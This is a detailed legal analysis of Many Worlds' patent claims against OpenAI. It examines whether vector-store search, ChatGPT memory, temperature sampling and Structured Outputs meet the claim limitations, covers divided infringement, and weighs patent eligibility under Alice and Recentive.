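ManyWorlds, Inc. filed its '742 application in October 2011 with 20 claims, three of them independent, meaning they don't incorporate another claim. Applicants often add limitations before the Patent Office grants a patent, so the claims that issued in March 2014 may be narrower. The original claims are still a useful test, because OpenAI's products are unlikely to meet narrower claims if they don't meet the original ones.

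The eighth claim in the application describes a system with two main parts:

1. A "contextual scope function", running on a computer, establishes a contextual neighborhood within a structure based on a fuzzy network.
2. A "discovery function" generates a recommendation in accordance with that neighborhood and with an inference from a plurality of usage behaviors.

Many Worlds says that OpenAI's vector-store indexes are the fuzzy network because they organize content by degree of relatedness. The simplest vector index, called a flat index, is a list of embeddings that records no relationships among the chunks. When a query arrives, the software calculates similarity between the query and a chunk, rather than between chunks. OpenAI can therefore argue that a flat index is not a network.

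Many Worlds could draw on the 2012 application to reply. The application allows relationships among objects to be "transient in nature", so Many Worlds can argue that they may exist only while a search is running. It also allows a system to keep its objects in flat files. Since any kind of information can be a node, Many Worlds could treat the query as a node and the similarity scores as its affinities to the chunks.

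These passages are less helpful than they first appear, because they describe the inventors' adaptive systems in general, where objects have relationships only "if they exist". The definition of a fuzzy network requires relationships among the nodes. The reference to flat files concerns how a system stores objects, not how it relates them. Treating the query as a node is the better argument, although the resulting network is odd because it exists only during a search.

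OpenAI may not use a flat index. Some systems link each vector to several of its nearest neighbors and search by moving from link to link. *Scalable graph-based vector storage and search in distributed storage systems* (Ferhatosmanoglu, Kutsy and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon patent, describes a design of this kind. If OpenAI uses a graph, Many Worlds can point to an actual network of chunks. But many graph indexes store only which vectors are neighbors, not the strength of each link. Under the Many Worlds inventors' own definition, a network whose links either exist or don't is non-fuzzy. Many Worlds would have to argue that the links are still "by degree" because the software chose them by measuring distances. OpenAI has not said publicly which design it uses, so this may be one of the first things Many Worlds looks for in the source code.

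#### Do thresholds and limits set a neighborhood's scope?

Even if an index counts as a fuzzy network, Many Worlds must still identify a function that establishes a neighborhood within it. Some of the controls it lists are more convincing than others.

A score threshold is the best match. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.7 kept A and C because they were close enough to the query, much as a neighborhood might include every document with an affinity of at least 0.7. A result limit fits less well because it restricts how many results come back, rather than how far from the query the system looks. A limit of two would also keep A and C, but it would keep two documents even if both were far from the query. Reranking and hybrid search don't set a boundary. Reranking only changes the order of the results, though this can affect which ones pass a threshold or limit applied afterward, and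 hybrid search changes how the system judges relevance.

OpenAI can also argue that File Search applies its threshold too late. File Search finds and scores candidates first, then discards the weak ones. On this view, the threshold only shortens a list of results and doesn't establish an area within the network. Many Worlds can reply that the original claim doesn't require the system to draw the boundary before searching, and that the results are the same either way.

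The original eighth claim also doesn't require the user to choose the scope. A dependent claim adds the requirement that the function set the scope "at a level set by a user". Courts usually presume that an independent claim is broader than its dependent claims, so under the original wording a threshold chosen by OpenAI could count. This would help Many Worlds with ChatGPT, where users don't set retrieval thresholds.

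#### Does one product combine retrieval with behavior?

The last limitation is probably the hardest for Many Worlds to prove, because it requires a single recommendation to depend on both the neighborhood and an inference from behavior. Many Worlds can't combine the vector index from one product with the memory from another unless the two work together in an accused system.

| Product | Searches embedded content? | Who controls how much comes back? | Uses past behavior? |
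|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Stores and File Search | Yes | The developer, within OpenAI's limits | Not by default |
| ChatGPT Projects | Probably, for uploaded files | OpenAI | Earlier chats, if memory is on |
| ChatGPT Search | Not public | OpenAI | Memories can change the query |
| ChatGPT Shopping Research | Not public | OpenAI | Memories and reactions to products |
| ChatGPT Memory | Not public | OpenAI | Yes |

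The developer tools have the clearest vector index and scope controls, but they do not obviously infer anything from user behavior. ChatGPT Search and Shopping Research use past behavior, but the technical details of their search systems are mostly secret, and those systems may rely heavily on conventional web search.

ChatGPT Projects may be Many Worlds' most promising target. A project groups files and conversations on one subject. Suppose a user uploads bicycle manuals to a project, asks about brakes in six chats, and then asks what to inspect before a long ride. ChatGPT might retrieve passages about inspections and write mostly about brakes because of the earlier chats. Many Worlds would call the answer a recommendation that depends on both retrieved content and inferred interests.

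OpenAI could respond that the search ignored the earlier chats, and that the language model merely received two pieces of text and used both. This defense depends on what counts as the discovery function. It is strong if the function includes only the search, but Many Worlds has a reasonable case if the function also includes the language model that writes the answer. Many Worlds' case would be stronger still if it found that ChatGPT uses past chats to rewrite the query for a search of the project's files, because behavior would then affect the retrieval itself.

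The defendants in *I/P Engine* objected that the claims listed three separate systems performing different tasks, while the patent owner argued that all three could be the same system. The Federal Circuit held in *Becton, Dickinson v. Tyco Healthcare* (2010) that listing elements separately normally implies distinct components. If Many Worlds argues that a single search operation is both the scope function and the discovery function, OpenAI can make the same objection. Many Worlds can probably avoid it by treating the threshold as the scope function and the search and language model together as the discovery function.

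The parties may also disagree about whether telling ChatGPT something is a "usage behavior". If a user writes "I am vegan", OpenAI can say that ChatGPT has recorded a statement and inferred nothing. The application uses the term to cover any behavior a person exhibits while using the system, including keystrokes and mouse clicks. But the claim also requires an inference from more than one behavior, so six chats about brakes fit its wording much better than one statement about diet.

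Arguing that search results aren't recommendations probably won't help OpenAI much, because two of the original dependent claims cover a recommendation generated in response to a search request. But the application's final independent claim would be harder for Many Worlds to use, because it requires an affinity vector containing one user's values for several objects. Neither a note saying that a user likes cycling nor an embedding of that note is such a vector.

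### The '433 patent: interests by topic

Judging by IPWatchdog's description, the '433 claim that Many Worlds is asserting requires embedded content objects, relevance scores, and an inference from usage behavior about the user's interest in particular topics. The system presumably has to use all three to produce a recommendation.

OpenAI's retrieval clearly has embedded content and relevance scores. But a chunk's relevance score measures how well the chunk matches a query, not how interested the user is in a topic over time. A person who hates cycling but has to repair a child's bicycle will get high scores for passages about chains. If the claim requires the relevance scores themselves to express the user's interests, OpenAI has a good argument that they don't.

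Many Worlds will therefore need ChatGPT's memory for this patent too. A memory such as "is training for a marathon" concerns a topic but has no number attached. If the claim requires a value for each topic, such as 0.8 for running and 0.3 for cooking, a collection of sentences doesn't obviously meet it. Many Worlds could argue under the doctrine of equivalents that a sentence does the same job as a number. OpenAI would answer that the two work in substantially different ways, because software can calculate a ranking from numbers, while a language model has to interpret a sentence.

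The summary that Willison extracted could help Many Worlds because it gave the percentage of recent messages in each category, a figure based on behavior. But some categories were kinds of task, such as creating an image, rather than subjects of interest. Many Worlds would also have to show that ChatGPT used the percentages to recommend content, not just that it stored them.

Shopping Research may be the better example. If someone rejects three heavy bicycles and asks for more like a light one, Shopping Research can infer a preference from several actions and use it to choose what to show next. That is close to what the inventors meant by adaptive recommendation. It is less clear whether Shopping Research finds products by comparing embeddings or tracks preferences by topic. IPWatchdog doesn't list the products accused under the '433 patent, so Many Worlds may be relying on different features.

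### When developers and OpenAI divide the steps

A developer who uses File Search chooses and uploads the files, sets a threshold and sends the questions. OpenAI splits and embeds the files, runs the search and returns the results. If a method claim requires steps from both, neither performs the whole method alone, a situation lawyers call divided infringement.

The leading case, *Akamai v. Limelight*, involved a similar arrangement. Limelight delivered web content for its customers over a network of servers. The customers performed one step of Akamai's patented method by tagging the content they wanted Limelight to deliver. In 2015 the Federal Circuit decided that Limelight directly infringed the patent. The court held that a company is responsible for another's steps if it makes those steps a condition of using its service and determines how or when the other company performs them.

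Uploading fits that rule fairly well. A developer can't search an empty vector store, and OpenAI specifies how to add files and which formats it accepts. Setting a threshold fits less well, because File Search works without one. If a claim requires the user to set the scope, OpenAI can argue that it isn't responsible for a setting developers choose to use. Many Worlds would then try to show that the developers directly infringe and that OpenAI induces them to, for example by publishing instructions for the setting.

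Divided infringement may not be much of an obstacle for the '603 patent. OpenAI embeds the files and the query, compares the vectors and returns the content on its own systems. The developer's upload matters only if the claim includes uploading as a step. A claim that begins with content already in storage, or with a computer receiving it, would avoid the problem, and patent lawyers usually try to write claims that way.

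The first claim of the original '742 application has two steps, "invoking" a contextual scope function and "receiving" a recommendation. These steps describe the person or program asking for a recommendation rather than the server producing it. When a developer's program calls File Search, that program performs both steps. Inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's own software calls the search tool and receives the results, so Many Worlds can argue that OpenAI performs the method by itself. OpenAI could respond that the recommendation is the finished answer, which the user, not OpenAI, receives.

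System claims, such as the application's eighth claim, follow a different rule. In *Centillion v. Qwest* (2011), the patent covered a billing system that combined a phone company's computers with a customer's personal computer. The Federal Circuit held that the customer could "use" the entire system by controlling and benefiting from it, even though the phone company owned and operated most of it. The phone company did not use the whole system itself, because it never put the customer's computer into service. OpenAI is more exposed if every claimed component runs on servers it controls, since it would then make and use the system itself. If the claim also requires the developer's own software, perhaps because that software tracks how customers behave, the developer is the more likely direct infringer and Many Worlds would have to rely on inducement.

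## Does ChatGPT's text generation infringe? The two language patents

Many Worlds will probably find it harder to prove infringement of its two text-generation patents than of the '603 search patent. The '388 patent appears to require a control over randomness that OpenAI gives to many developers but not to ordinary ChatGPT users. The '202 patent appears to require rules of syntax, but a language model learns grammar from examples.

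### How a language model chooses words

Suppose the bicycle manufacturer's chatbot has so far written "To stop the slipping, replace the". The model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 200,000 entries in several of OpenAI's models. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next, given the patterns in the model's training data. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. It adds that token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the answer or reaches a length limit.

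Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. An early difference also affects the rest of the answer. If the software draws "cassette", the answer may discuss worn teeth, while "chain" may lead to advice on buying a new chain.

Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more predictable or more varied. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is:

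p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. The bottom of the fraction adds up the results for all the tokens, so the probabilities total 100%.

In a vocabulary of only three tokens, the scores might be 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The first token's probability is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or about 67%. The table shows the rounded results at three temperatures.

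| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cassette | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| chain | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| derailleur | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the tokens but never changes their order. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. At exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software usually just takes the top token every time.

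A related setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software keeps tokens, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. With a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, it would keep "cassette" and "chain", which together have about 91%, and drop "derailleur". It would then rescale the remaining probabilities to 73% and 27%.

### Where OpenAI offers these controls

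Developers' programs send requests to OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API), which has long let developers set a temperature between 0 and 2, or a top-p value. ChatGPT has no equivalent control. Its users can pick a personality or write standing instructions, but these add to the text the model works from and don't change any number in the sampling formula.

OpenAI has also restricted the settings in its API. Its reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer, generally don't accept them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 to developers in August 2025, the API returned an error if a request to it included a temperature. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2, released that December, allowed temperature and top-p only when the developer turned reasoning off. The older GPT-4.1 accepted both.

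If OpenAI kept the same arrangement for its GPT-6 models, a developer who uses their reasoning can't supply either setting. Many Worlds will need to establish for each model whether it accepts them, which should be easy because the API either accepts a setting or rejects it.

These restrictions matter more because the '388 patent dates from May 2025, less than three months before GPT-5 came out. Temperature had been a standard setting on OpenAI's main models for years before that, but a company generally can't infringe a patent before it exists.

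### The '388 patent: adjustable randomness and a retrieved theme

According to IPWatchdog, Many Worlds alleges that OpenAI infringes the '388 patent with its "generation stack", the software that produces answers. The description suggests a claim with about four limitations, though the issued claim may be worded differently.

| Likely limitation | What Many Worlds points to | OpenAI's possible objection |
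|---|---|---|
| The user supplies a setting | Documented sampling controls | ChatGPT and some API models don't offer them |
| The system applies the setting to a probabilistic selection | Temperature or top-p in the choice of tokens | At a temperature of zero, nothing is left to chance |
| The system generates successive syntactical elements, each conditioned on the last | Generation one token at a time | A token may be only a fragment of a word |
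| The communication has a theme derived from the vector of a retrieved content object | Answers that use retrieved material | The model receives the object's text, not its stored vector |

A single API request can combine all four. For example, a developer could ask GPT-4.1 to answer a question using File Search at a temperature of 0.8. If the developer omits the temperature, the API uses a default, and OpenAI can argue that no user supplied a setting. Many Worlds therefore needs evidence that developers set the temperature in requests that use retrieval. OpenAI's records of API requests may show how often they do.

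#### Who is the user?

The bicycle company's developer chooses the temperature, but its customer reads the answer. If the claim requires the same user to do both, this arrangement may not infringe. Many Worlds could respond that the developer's program is the user, because it sends the setting and receives the answer before passing it on. Flinn and Moneypenny have defined "user" in other patents to include a computer system, which would support this reading if the '388 specification has the same definition. Many Worlds could also point to OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, where one developer can set the temperature with a slider and read the result.

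Infringement is harder to prove for ChatGPT. Many Worlds might argue that a user who writes "be more imaginative" has supplied a setting, since those words can change the probability of every token that follows. But any words in a prompt can do that, and if they all count as settings, the limitation excludes almost nothing. Courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a claim pointless. The reported allegation also concerns documented sampling controls, which suggests that Many Worlds is relying mainly on the API.

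#### Tokens as "syntactical elements"

Each token a model generates depends on all the text before it, including the previous token. That should satisfy a requirement that each element be conditioned on the one before it, unless the claim requires it to depend on that element alone.

OpenAI has a somewhat better argument about word fragments. A long or rare word such as "derailleur" may be split into several tokens, and a fragment like "eur" has no syntactic role in a sentence. But many common words are single tokens, so a typical answer contains many whole words generated one after another. Many Worlds could also argue that several tokens together form one element.

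The inventors' other work suggests that they used "syntactical elements" loosely, as a general term for pieces of language. *Streams of Attention Method, System, and Apparatus* (Flinn and Moneypenny, 2016) describes syntactical elements that a computer could obtain from messages it received or generated internally. A judge who adopts this general meaning would probably treat tokens as syntactical elements.

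#### What does "probabilistic" mean?

Under Many Worlds' best reading, a selection is probabilistic if the system uses probabilities to make it. Temperature fits this reading almost perfectly, because its only purpose is to change the probabilities the software uses to draw a token.

OpenAI may look for a narrower meaning in the inventors' earlier applications. *Streams of Attention* applies "a probabilistic analysis" to syntactical elements to decide what a system should focus on. In another application, Flinn and Moneypenny linked facts about a subject to records of what people did, and attached probabilities to some of the links. Suppose a system has a record that Ana saved a pump report, and assigns an 80% probability that the report concerns corrosion. The system can infer that Ana is probably interested in corrosion, recommend an article about it, and explain the recommendation in words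 that convey its level of confidence.

In that example, the probability measures uncertainty about a fact, and the system need not choose its words at random. Other developers of conversational software used the word similarly. MIT Technology Review's *How uncertainty could help a machine hold a more eloquent conversation* describes a company, Gamalon, whose "probabilistic technique" let a chatbot make its best guess about what a person meant. OpenAI could therefore argue that a "probabilistically tunable" conversation is one where the user adjusts how certain the system must be, or how certain it sounds. Temperature adjusts neither, since a model can state a falsehood confidently at any temperature.

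This reading would avoid infringement, but it looks weaker than Many Worlds'. If IPWatchdog's summary matches the claim, the claim connects the user's setting to the selection of elements, and a judge should give that context more weight than the inventors' usage elsewhere. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Dey* (2002), the Federal Circuit declined to apply arguments made while obtaining one patent to another, formally unrelated patent, although the two patents shared an inventor, an owner and a subject. The earlier applications would matter more if the '388 patent incorporates their text or claims priority from them.

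The judge could also compromise by ruling that a probabilistic selection must involve an element of chance. Selection at temperatures above zero would still qualify, but a developer who sets the temperature to zero to get consistent answers would fall outside the claim.

#### Where does the theme of an answer come from?

The theme limitation may be OpenAI's best defense to this count. When a customer asks why the chain slips, File Search compares vectors to find a passage about worn cassettes, then gives the model the passage's text. The model doesn't use the stored vector when it writes the answer. OpenAI can argue that the theme came from the customer's question and the details from the passage's words, so nothing about the theme derives from a vector.

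Many Worlds can answer that "derived from" allows for intermediate steps. File Search selected the passage because of its vector, and the answer is about worn cassettes because of that passage. The argument is stronger when the customer's request leaves the subject open. If someone asks the chatbot for "a maintenance tip", the retrieved passage may determine whether the answer is about brakes or tires. If Many Worlds can show that OpenAI's systems work this way for some requests, it doesn't matter that other requests specify their own theme.

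The language model processes the retrieved passage by converting its tokens into vectors and calculating with them. Instead of relying on the stored vector, Many Worlds could argue that these internal vectors represent the passage and directly shape the answer. OpenAI would reply that they represent individual tokens in context, while the claim requires a vector that represents the content object as a whole. If the claim requires the system to derive the theme from the same vector it used for retrieval, Many Worlds can't use this argument.

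The judge may also have to decide whether the system must identify a theme as a separate step. On OpenAI's narrowest reading, the software would first use a vector to choose a theme, such as "worn drivetrain parts", and then generate text about it. OpenAI's public documentation doesn't describe such a step. On Many Worlds' reading, a theme is what the finished message is about. IPWatchdog's paraphrase, in which the system delivers a communication "whose theme is derived from" a vector, is closer to the broader reading. But it paraphrases Many Worlds' complaint, and Many Worlds had a strong incentive to describe the claim in terms that fit ChatGPT.

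If the judge accepts this broad reading of "theme", the '388 count would be fairly strong for API requests that combine retrieval with a user-chosen temperature. It would probably fail if the judge requires a separate step.

### The '202 patent: words chosen for relevance and interest

The '202 patent doesn't appear to require a control over randomness. *Inferential-based communications method and system* (Flinn and Moneypenny, 2020) describes a system that selects words for a message using two sets of values. One set reflects how relevant pieces of text are to some content. The other reflects what the system has inferred from a person's behavior, such as their interest or expertise in a topic.

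A simple program could analyze a bicycle manual and give "cassette" a relevancy of 0.9, "mud" 0.7 and "warranty" 0.1. Because a customer keeps opening articles about mountain biking, the program gives that topic a value of 0.8 and road racing 0.2. Under one of its rules, a tip consists of a verb, "the", the name of a part, and a phrase beginning with "after". The program fills in this pattern with suitable words and sends the customer "Clean the cassette after riding in mud".

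The asserted claim probably requires syntactical rules, because IPWatchdog's account of the allegation includes "enforced syntactical rules". The patent's abstract suggests the rules are optional, since it says that words "may be selected and/or arranged in accordance with syntactical rules". If the applicant added this requirement to get the claim granted, Many Worlds will have trouble using the doctrine of equivalents to meet it.

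#### Which numbers measure relevance?

ChatGPT calculates many numbers while producing an answer, and Many Worlds must identify some that measure relevance to content. The next-token scores are an obvious candidate because they directly determine which word appears, but they measure how well a token continues the text. For example, the word "the" often gets a very high score, even though it is no more relevant to bicycle repair than to cooking.

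Attention weights fit better. When the model predicts the word after "replace the", attention can give more weight to "cassette" in a retrieved passage than to "warranty", which is close to an inference about the relevance of a textual element. OpenAI can reply that a model calculates many sets of attention weights in many layers, that they often have no clear meaning to a person, and that they affect word choice only through a long series of further calculations. Whether this matters depends on how directly the claim requires the values to control word selection.

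The abstract helps Many Worlds in one respect. The system it describes can determine relevancy with "Bayesian or statistical learning-based methods", so OpenAI will struggle to argue that the values can't come from a trained model.

#### Does behavior change the words?

Many Worlds has to show that topic values derived from behavior affect the choice of words, so it again has to rely on ChatGPT's memory. As with the '433 patent, the difficulty is that a remembered sentence is not obviously a value.

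The reference to expertise gives Many Worlds a useful example. Suppose a user has spent months asking ChatGPT detailed questions about rebuilding bicycle wheels. If ChatGPT draws on those conversations, it may write "cassette" where it would have written "the cluster of gears on the back wheel" for a beginner. The user's past behavior has then changed the words, much as the patent describes. OpenAI would answer that ChatGPT processed some additional text about the user and never calculated a value for the user's expertise in bicycles. Many Worlds would need the source code or testimony from engineers to show otherwise.

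#### Are learned patterns "syntactical rules"?

Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model behind ChatGPT so that its predictions fit a huge amount of text. As a result, the model gives "are" a much higher probability than "is" after "the cassettes", even though it has no list of grammatical rules.

The best reading for Many Worlds is that a syntactical rule is any regularity that governs how words fit together, whether a person wrote it or a computer learned it. ChatGPT rarely produces an ungrammatical sentence by accident, so something in the model keeps its sentences grammatical. Many Worlds can add that patent claims may cover later technology. In *SuperGuide v. DirecTV* (2004), the Federal Circuit held that a claim to receiving television signals could include digital signals, although broadcasts were analog when the inventors applied for the patent.

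OpenAI would say that a rule is something explicit that the system applies to the words, so a high probability doesn't count as one. ChatGPT will usually write a sentence with three grammatical mistakes when asked, which is hard to explain if the system enforces rules.

Technical usage before and around the time of the patent partly supports OpenAI. In Heidorn (1999), a patent on analyzing sentences, a diagram of earlier technology shows "syntax rules" as a separate component that supplies a "syntactical subsystem". The lecture slides in Saarland Informatics Campus' *Sprachgenerierung* list rule-based generation separately from statistical and neural methods, and present writing rules as the alternative to learning from data with the advice "Do not learn when you know!!"

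*Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2018) covers templates, handwritten grammars and statistical methods as different ways to turn a plan into a grammatical sentence, but some of the systems it describes combined them. In these hybrids, a grammar proposed several sentences and a statistical model picked the best. They look a lot like the '202 patent's combination of values and rules. The survey supports OpenAI's view that rules and statistics are different things, but it also shows that skilled readers in this period knew statistics could do some of what a grammar does.

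In *Phillips v. AWH* (2005), the Federal Circuit told judges to treat outside sources like these as less reliable than the patent and its examination record. If the '202 specification gives an example of a rule that a system learned from text, OpenAI's argument is much weaker. If every example is a template or a written grammar, that argument is stronger, although courts don't automatically limit a claim to the examples in the specification.

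Many Worlds' broad reading also creates a problem because the claim lists relevancy values and syntactical rules as separate limitations. ChatGPT calculates a single score for each token, and the same calculation favors both relevant and grammatical words. If Many Worlds relies on that score for both limitations, it is using one feature to satisfy two requirements. It can reduce the problem by pointing to attention weights for relevance and the rest of the network for grammar, but a neural network doesn't divide neatly in this way. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI probably has the stronger argument on this point.

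#### Output that must follow a format

OpenAI does sell a feature that enforces explicit rules. Structured Outputs, introduced in August 2024, lets a developer require an answer in a particular format. The bicycle company might want to turn each complaint into a repair ticket with two fields: "part", which must be "chain", "cassette" or "derailleur", and "urgent", which must be true or false. OpenAI's software converts these requirements into a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted sequence. Before each draw, the software sets to zero the probability of any token that would break the rules.

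In the three-token example, suppose the company removes "cassette" from the list of permitted parts. The software then can't draw it, even though it has the highest score. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "chain" rises to 73% and that of "derailleur" to 27%.

When OpenAI launched the feature, it reported that training alone had brought a model to 93% on its test of following complicated formats, and that enforcing the grammar raised the score to 100%. The difference illustrates OpenAI's likely argument about ordinary text, which is that a trained model usually follows a pattern but can still break it, unless a rule is enforced that makes this impossible.

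The same evidence makes Structured Outputs a much better match for "enforced syntactical rules" than ordinary conversation is. OpenAI could still object that these rules govern data formatting, not English. They control where a field begins and ends, but the model can write almost anything inside a free-text field. Many Worlds would answer that programmers commonly use "syntax" for formats like this. The objection is also weaker against a feature OpenAI added with GPT-5, which lets developers supply their own grammar for the text a model sends to a software tool. A developer could write a grammar that permits only English sentences of the form "Check the chain" or "Check the brakes".

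But as with the '742 patent, Many Worlds' best evidence comes from separate products. The API can enforce a format but doesn't track a person's interests by itself. ChatGPT has memory, but its ordinary answers don't have to follow a formal grammar. A developer could track what customers read, send OpenAI a list of their interests and require the reply to follow a format. The developer would then be supplying both the behavioral values and the rules, and Many Worlds would probably have to prove that OpenAI induced the developer to infringe.

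## Are the inventions eligible for patents at all?

OpenAI could infringe every patent in the suit and still owe nothing if US law doesn't allow patents on these kinds of inventions. All five patents are vulnerable to this defense. The '433 patent looks the most vulnerable, and the '388 patent probably has the best chance of surviving.

### The Alice test

Section 101 allows patents on "any new and useful process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter". Software usually fits that description. But the Supreme Court has long held that nobody can patent a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea, because other inventors need these as basic tools. Without this rule, someone could patent the idea of insurance and collect royalties from every insurer.

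In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Court told judges to apply this rule in two steps:

1. Decide whether the claim is "directed to" an abstract idea, meaning that the idea is the claim's real focus.
2. If it is, decide whether the claim's other elements, separately or as an ordered combination, add an "inventive concept" that makes it more than a patent on the idea itself.

Alice Corporation's patents covered a computer that acted as the middleman in a trade. It kept a running account for each party and allowed only the trades that both could pay for. The Court held that using a trusted middleman was an old commercial practice, and that having an ordinary computer do the middleman's job added nothing inventive.

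The Court didn't define "abstract idea", so judges mostly compare a claim with the claims in earlier cases. The hypothetical recipe claim would probably fail, because waiters already match dishes to a diner's taste for spice, and storing recipes and numbers on a server is ordinary computing. The claim could fail even if nobody had scored recipes for spiciness before, because novelty is a separate requirement.

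The Patent Office numbers the steps differently. In Step 1, it checks that a claim covers a process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter. Step 2A corresponds to the first Alice step and Step 2B to the second, so when IPWatchdog writes that Many Worlds relies on "Step 2B", it means the second Alice step.

### Many Worlds' two arguments

According to IPWatchdog, the complaint argues in the alternative:

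1. The claims do not recite abstract ideas, so they are eligible.
2. Even if they do, their ordered combination of elements is an inventive concept, so they are still eligible.

Many Worlds needs only one of the two arguments to succeed. It can also take a position between them, that a claim can mention an abstract idea, such as a formula, without being directed to it if the claim as a whole improves a technology. Many Worlds seems to have prepared for this in its complaint by crediting the inventions to "specific computer architectures", including fuzzy networks and vector representations.

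### A better computer or a better recommendation?

The most useful precedent for Many Worlds' first argument is *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016). A typical database has separate tables for customers, orders and so on, and someone must define each table's columns in advance. Enfish patented a database that kept everything in one table, where some of the rows defined the columns. Users could add a new kind of information by adding a row. According to Enfish's patents, this design made searches faster and used less memory. The Federal Circuit held that the claims were directed to an improvement in how computers work, so they passed step one.

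*Intellectual Ventures v. Capital One* (2015) is much less helpful. One patent in that case covered web pages tailored to the visitor using information such as browsing history or the time of day. The Federal Circuit compared this to newspapers that put different inserts in copies for different neighborhoods. It held that the idea was abstract and that the patent's "interactive interface" was just generic software. In *Broadband iTV v. Amazon* (2024), the same court rejected a patent on using a viewer's history to recommend categories of video.

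Enfish's table made the database itself work better, while the other two patents made the information a person received more relevant. Many Worlds' inventors often described the second kind of benefit. *Integrated interest and expertise-based discovery system and method* (2013), a related ManyWorlds patent outside the suit, says that relying on users' interests alone may be "inadequate in some cases for generating the most beneficial recommendations". OpenAI would say that Capital One's opponent had also tried to patent more beneficial recommendations.

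But the same patent describes converting other information structures into fuzzy networks, to give them "a greater capacity for adaptation". *Contextually transformed learning layer* (Flinn and Moneypenny, 2014) describes a protocol for converting a structure such as a hierarchy. A claim that explained how this conversion works would look a lot like Enfish's table. Many Worlds is not asserting either patent, but it can make a similar argument for the '742 patent, whose original claims required a structure based on a fuzzy network.

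That argument conflicts with Many Worlds' infringement case, in which Many Worlds may have to argue that a plain list of embeddings counts as a fuzzy network. A network that simple is hard to present as a special computer architecture. Courts must give a claim the same meaning for infringement and validity, so Many Worlds can't define the term broadly for one and narrowly for the other.

### Is vector search abstract?

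OpenAI will probably argue that the '603 patent's claim is directed to mathematics. Cosine similarity is a formula, and the other reported steps prepare numbers for it and return the result. The Federal Circuit considered a similar point in *Optis v. Apple* (2025), where the claims used a formula to work out where in a signal a phone should look for its instructions. The trial court in Marshall had found no abstract idea, but the Federal Circuit held that the claims were directed to a mathematical formula and sent the case back for the second step of the eligibility test.

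Patent Office examiners have objected to similar claims from other applicants. One examiner treated hardware that processed query and document embeddings as a mathematical concept, according to a record on Prosecution Insights, a site that republishes examination documents. Another rejected claims for a search method that used vector indexes prepared in advance. Even a more technical application from the search software company Elasticsearch, for compressing vector indexes and searching several graphs at once, initially received an eligibility rejection (Prosecution Insights, *Search System for Quantization of Vector Indices*). But applicants often overcome such rejections, and the Patent Office granted the '603 patent itself.

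Many Worlds can respond that finding stored data is a basic function of a computer, and that vector search improves that function by finding passages a keyword search would miss. Nobody searches this way by hand, because it requires comparing hundreds of numbers for each of thousands of passages.

This is a respectable argument, but the '603 claim appears less specific than the one in Enfish. The Enfish patent claimed a particular table and described how its rows and columns worked. The '603 claim, as reported, requires "neural network models" without specifying what kind or how to train them, which makes it vulnerable to the Federal Circuit's most important ruling on machine learning.

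#### Recentive and machine learning

*Recentive v. Fox* (2025) involved four television patents. According to Manatt's *Machine Learning AI Invention for Optimizing TV Scheduling*, two covered training a model on historical data to schedule events and adjusting the schedule as conditions changed. The other two used machine learning to create network maps, which determine what a broadcaster's stations show in each market. Recentive argued that nobody had used machine learning for these jobs before.

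The Federal Circuit held that this wasn't enough. According to Crowell & Moring's *First Impressions Matter* (2025), a claim is ineligible if it merely applies "established methods of machine learning to a new data environment". The court considered repeated training and updating a normal part of machine learning. Recentive's own description also hurt its case, because an invention that can use any machine learning technique probably doesn't improve one. Mondaq's *Not a Categorical Ban* quotes a passage saying that the invention could use "any suitable machine learning technology", including a neural network or a decision tree.

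Many Worlds can distinguish its patents from Recentive's. People had scheduled television by hand for decades, and Recentive gave that job to a computer. Vector search has no manual version, and search is a computing problem rather than a "new data environment". OpenAI would answer that the court looked for an improvement in machine learning itself, and that using an unspecified neural network to produce vectors doesn't improve neural networks.

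Recentive objected to this part of the ruling in its petition to the Supreme Court. According to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025), Recentive argued that the Federal Circuit had made applications of machine learning categorically ineligible unless they improved the underlying model. The Court declined the case in December 2025, which leaves the ruling in force but does not mean the justices agreed with it.

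The Federal Circuit has since applied the rule more widely. On July 7, 2026, it held two patents on analyzing orthodontic images ineligible in *Dental Monitoring v. Align*. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* describes the decision as extending Recentive from data analytics to image analysis and neural-network assessments. The decision is nonprecedential, so it doesn't bind later panels, but Many Worlds will find it harder to argue that Recentive lost only because its patents covered a business task like scheduling. OpenAI is more likely than not to win the first step on the '603 patent.

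### Is adjustable text generation abstract?

Eligibility is a closer question for the '388 patent. OpenAI can argue that it covers the idea of making a conversation more or less predictable, which people do whenever they choose to be more cautious or more imaginative. According to Prosecution Insights, a Patent Office examiner took this view of another applicant's chatbot claims, writing that modifying a conversation "mirrors human conversational adjustment". In another application, an examiner objected that the applicant had used a generative model "as a black box" to collect data, analyze it and produce text.

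Many Worlds can point out that people don't give every possible next word a probability and then draw one at random. As reported, the claimed setting acts on a particular step in the computer's process. In *McRO v. Bandai* (2016), the Federal Circuit considered claims on animating the lips of a talking character. Human animators had done this by eye, while the patented software followed specific rules about the timing of sounds and facial expressions. The court held the claims eligible because the rules, rather than the mere use of a computer, had improved the animation process.

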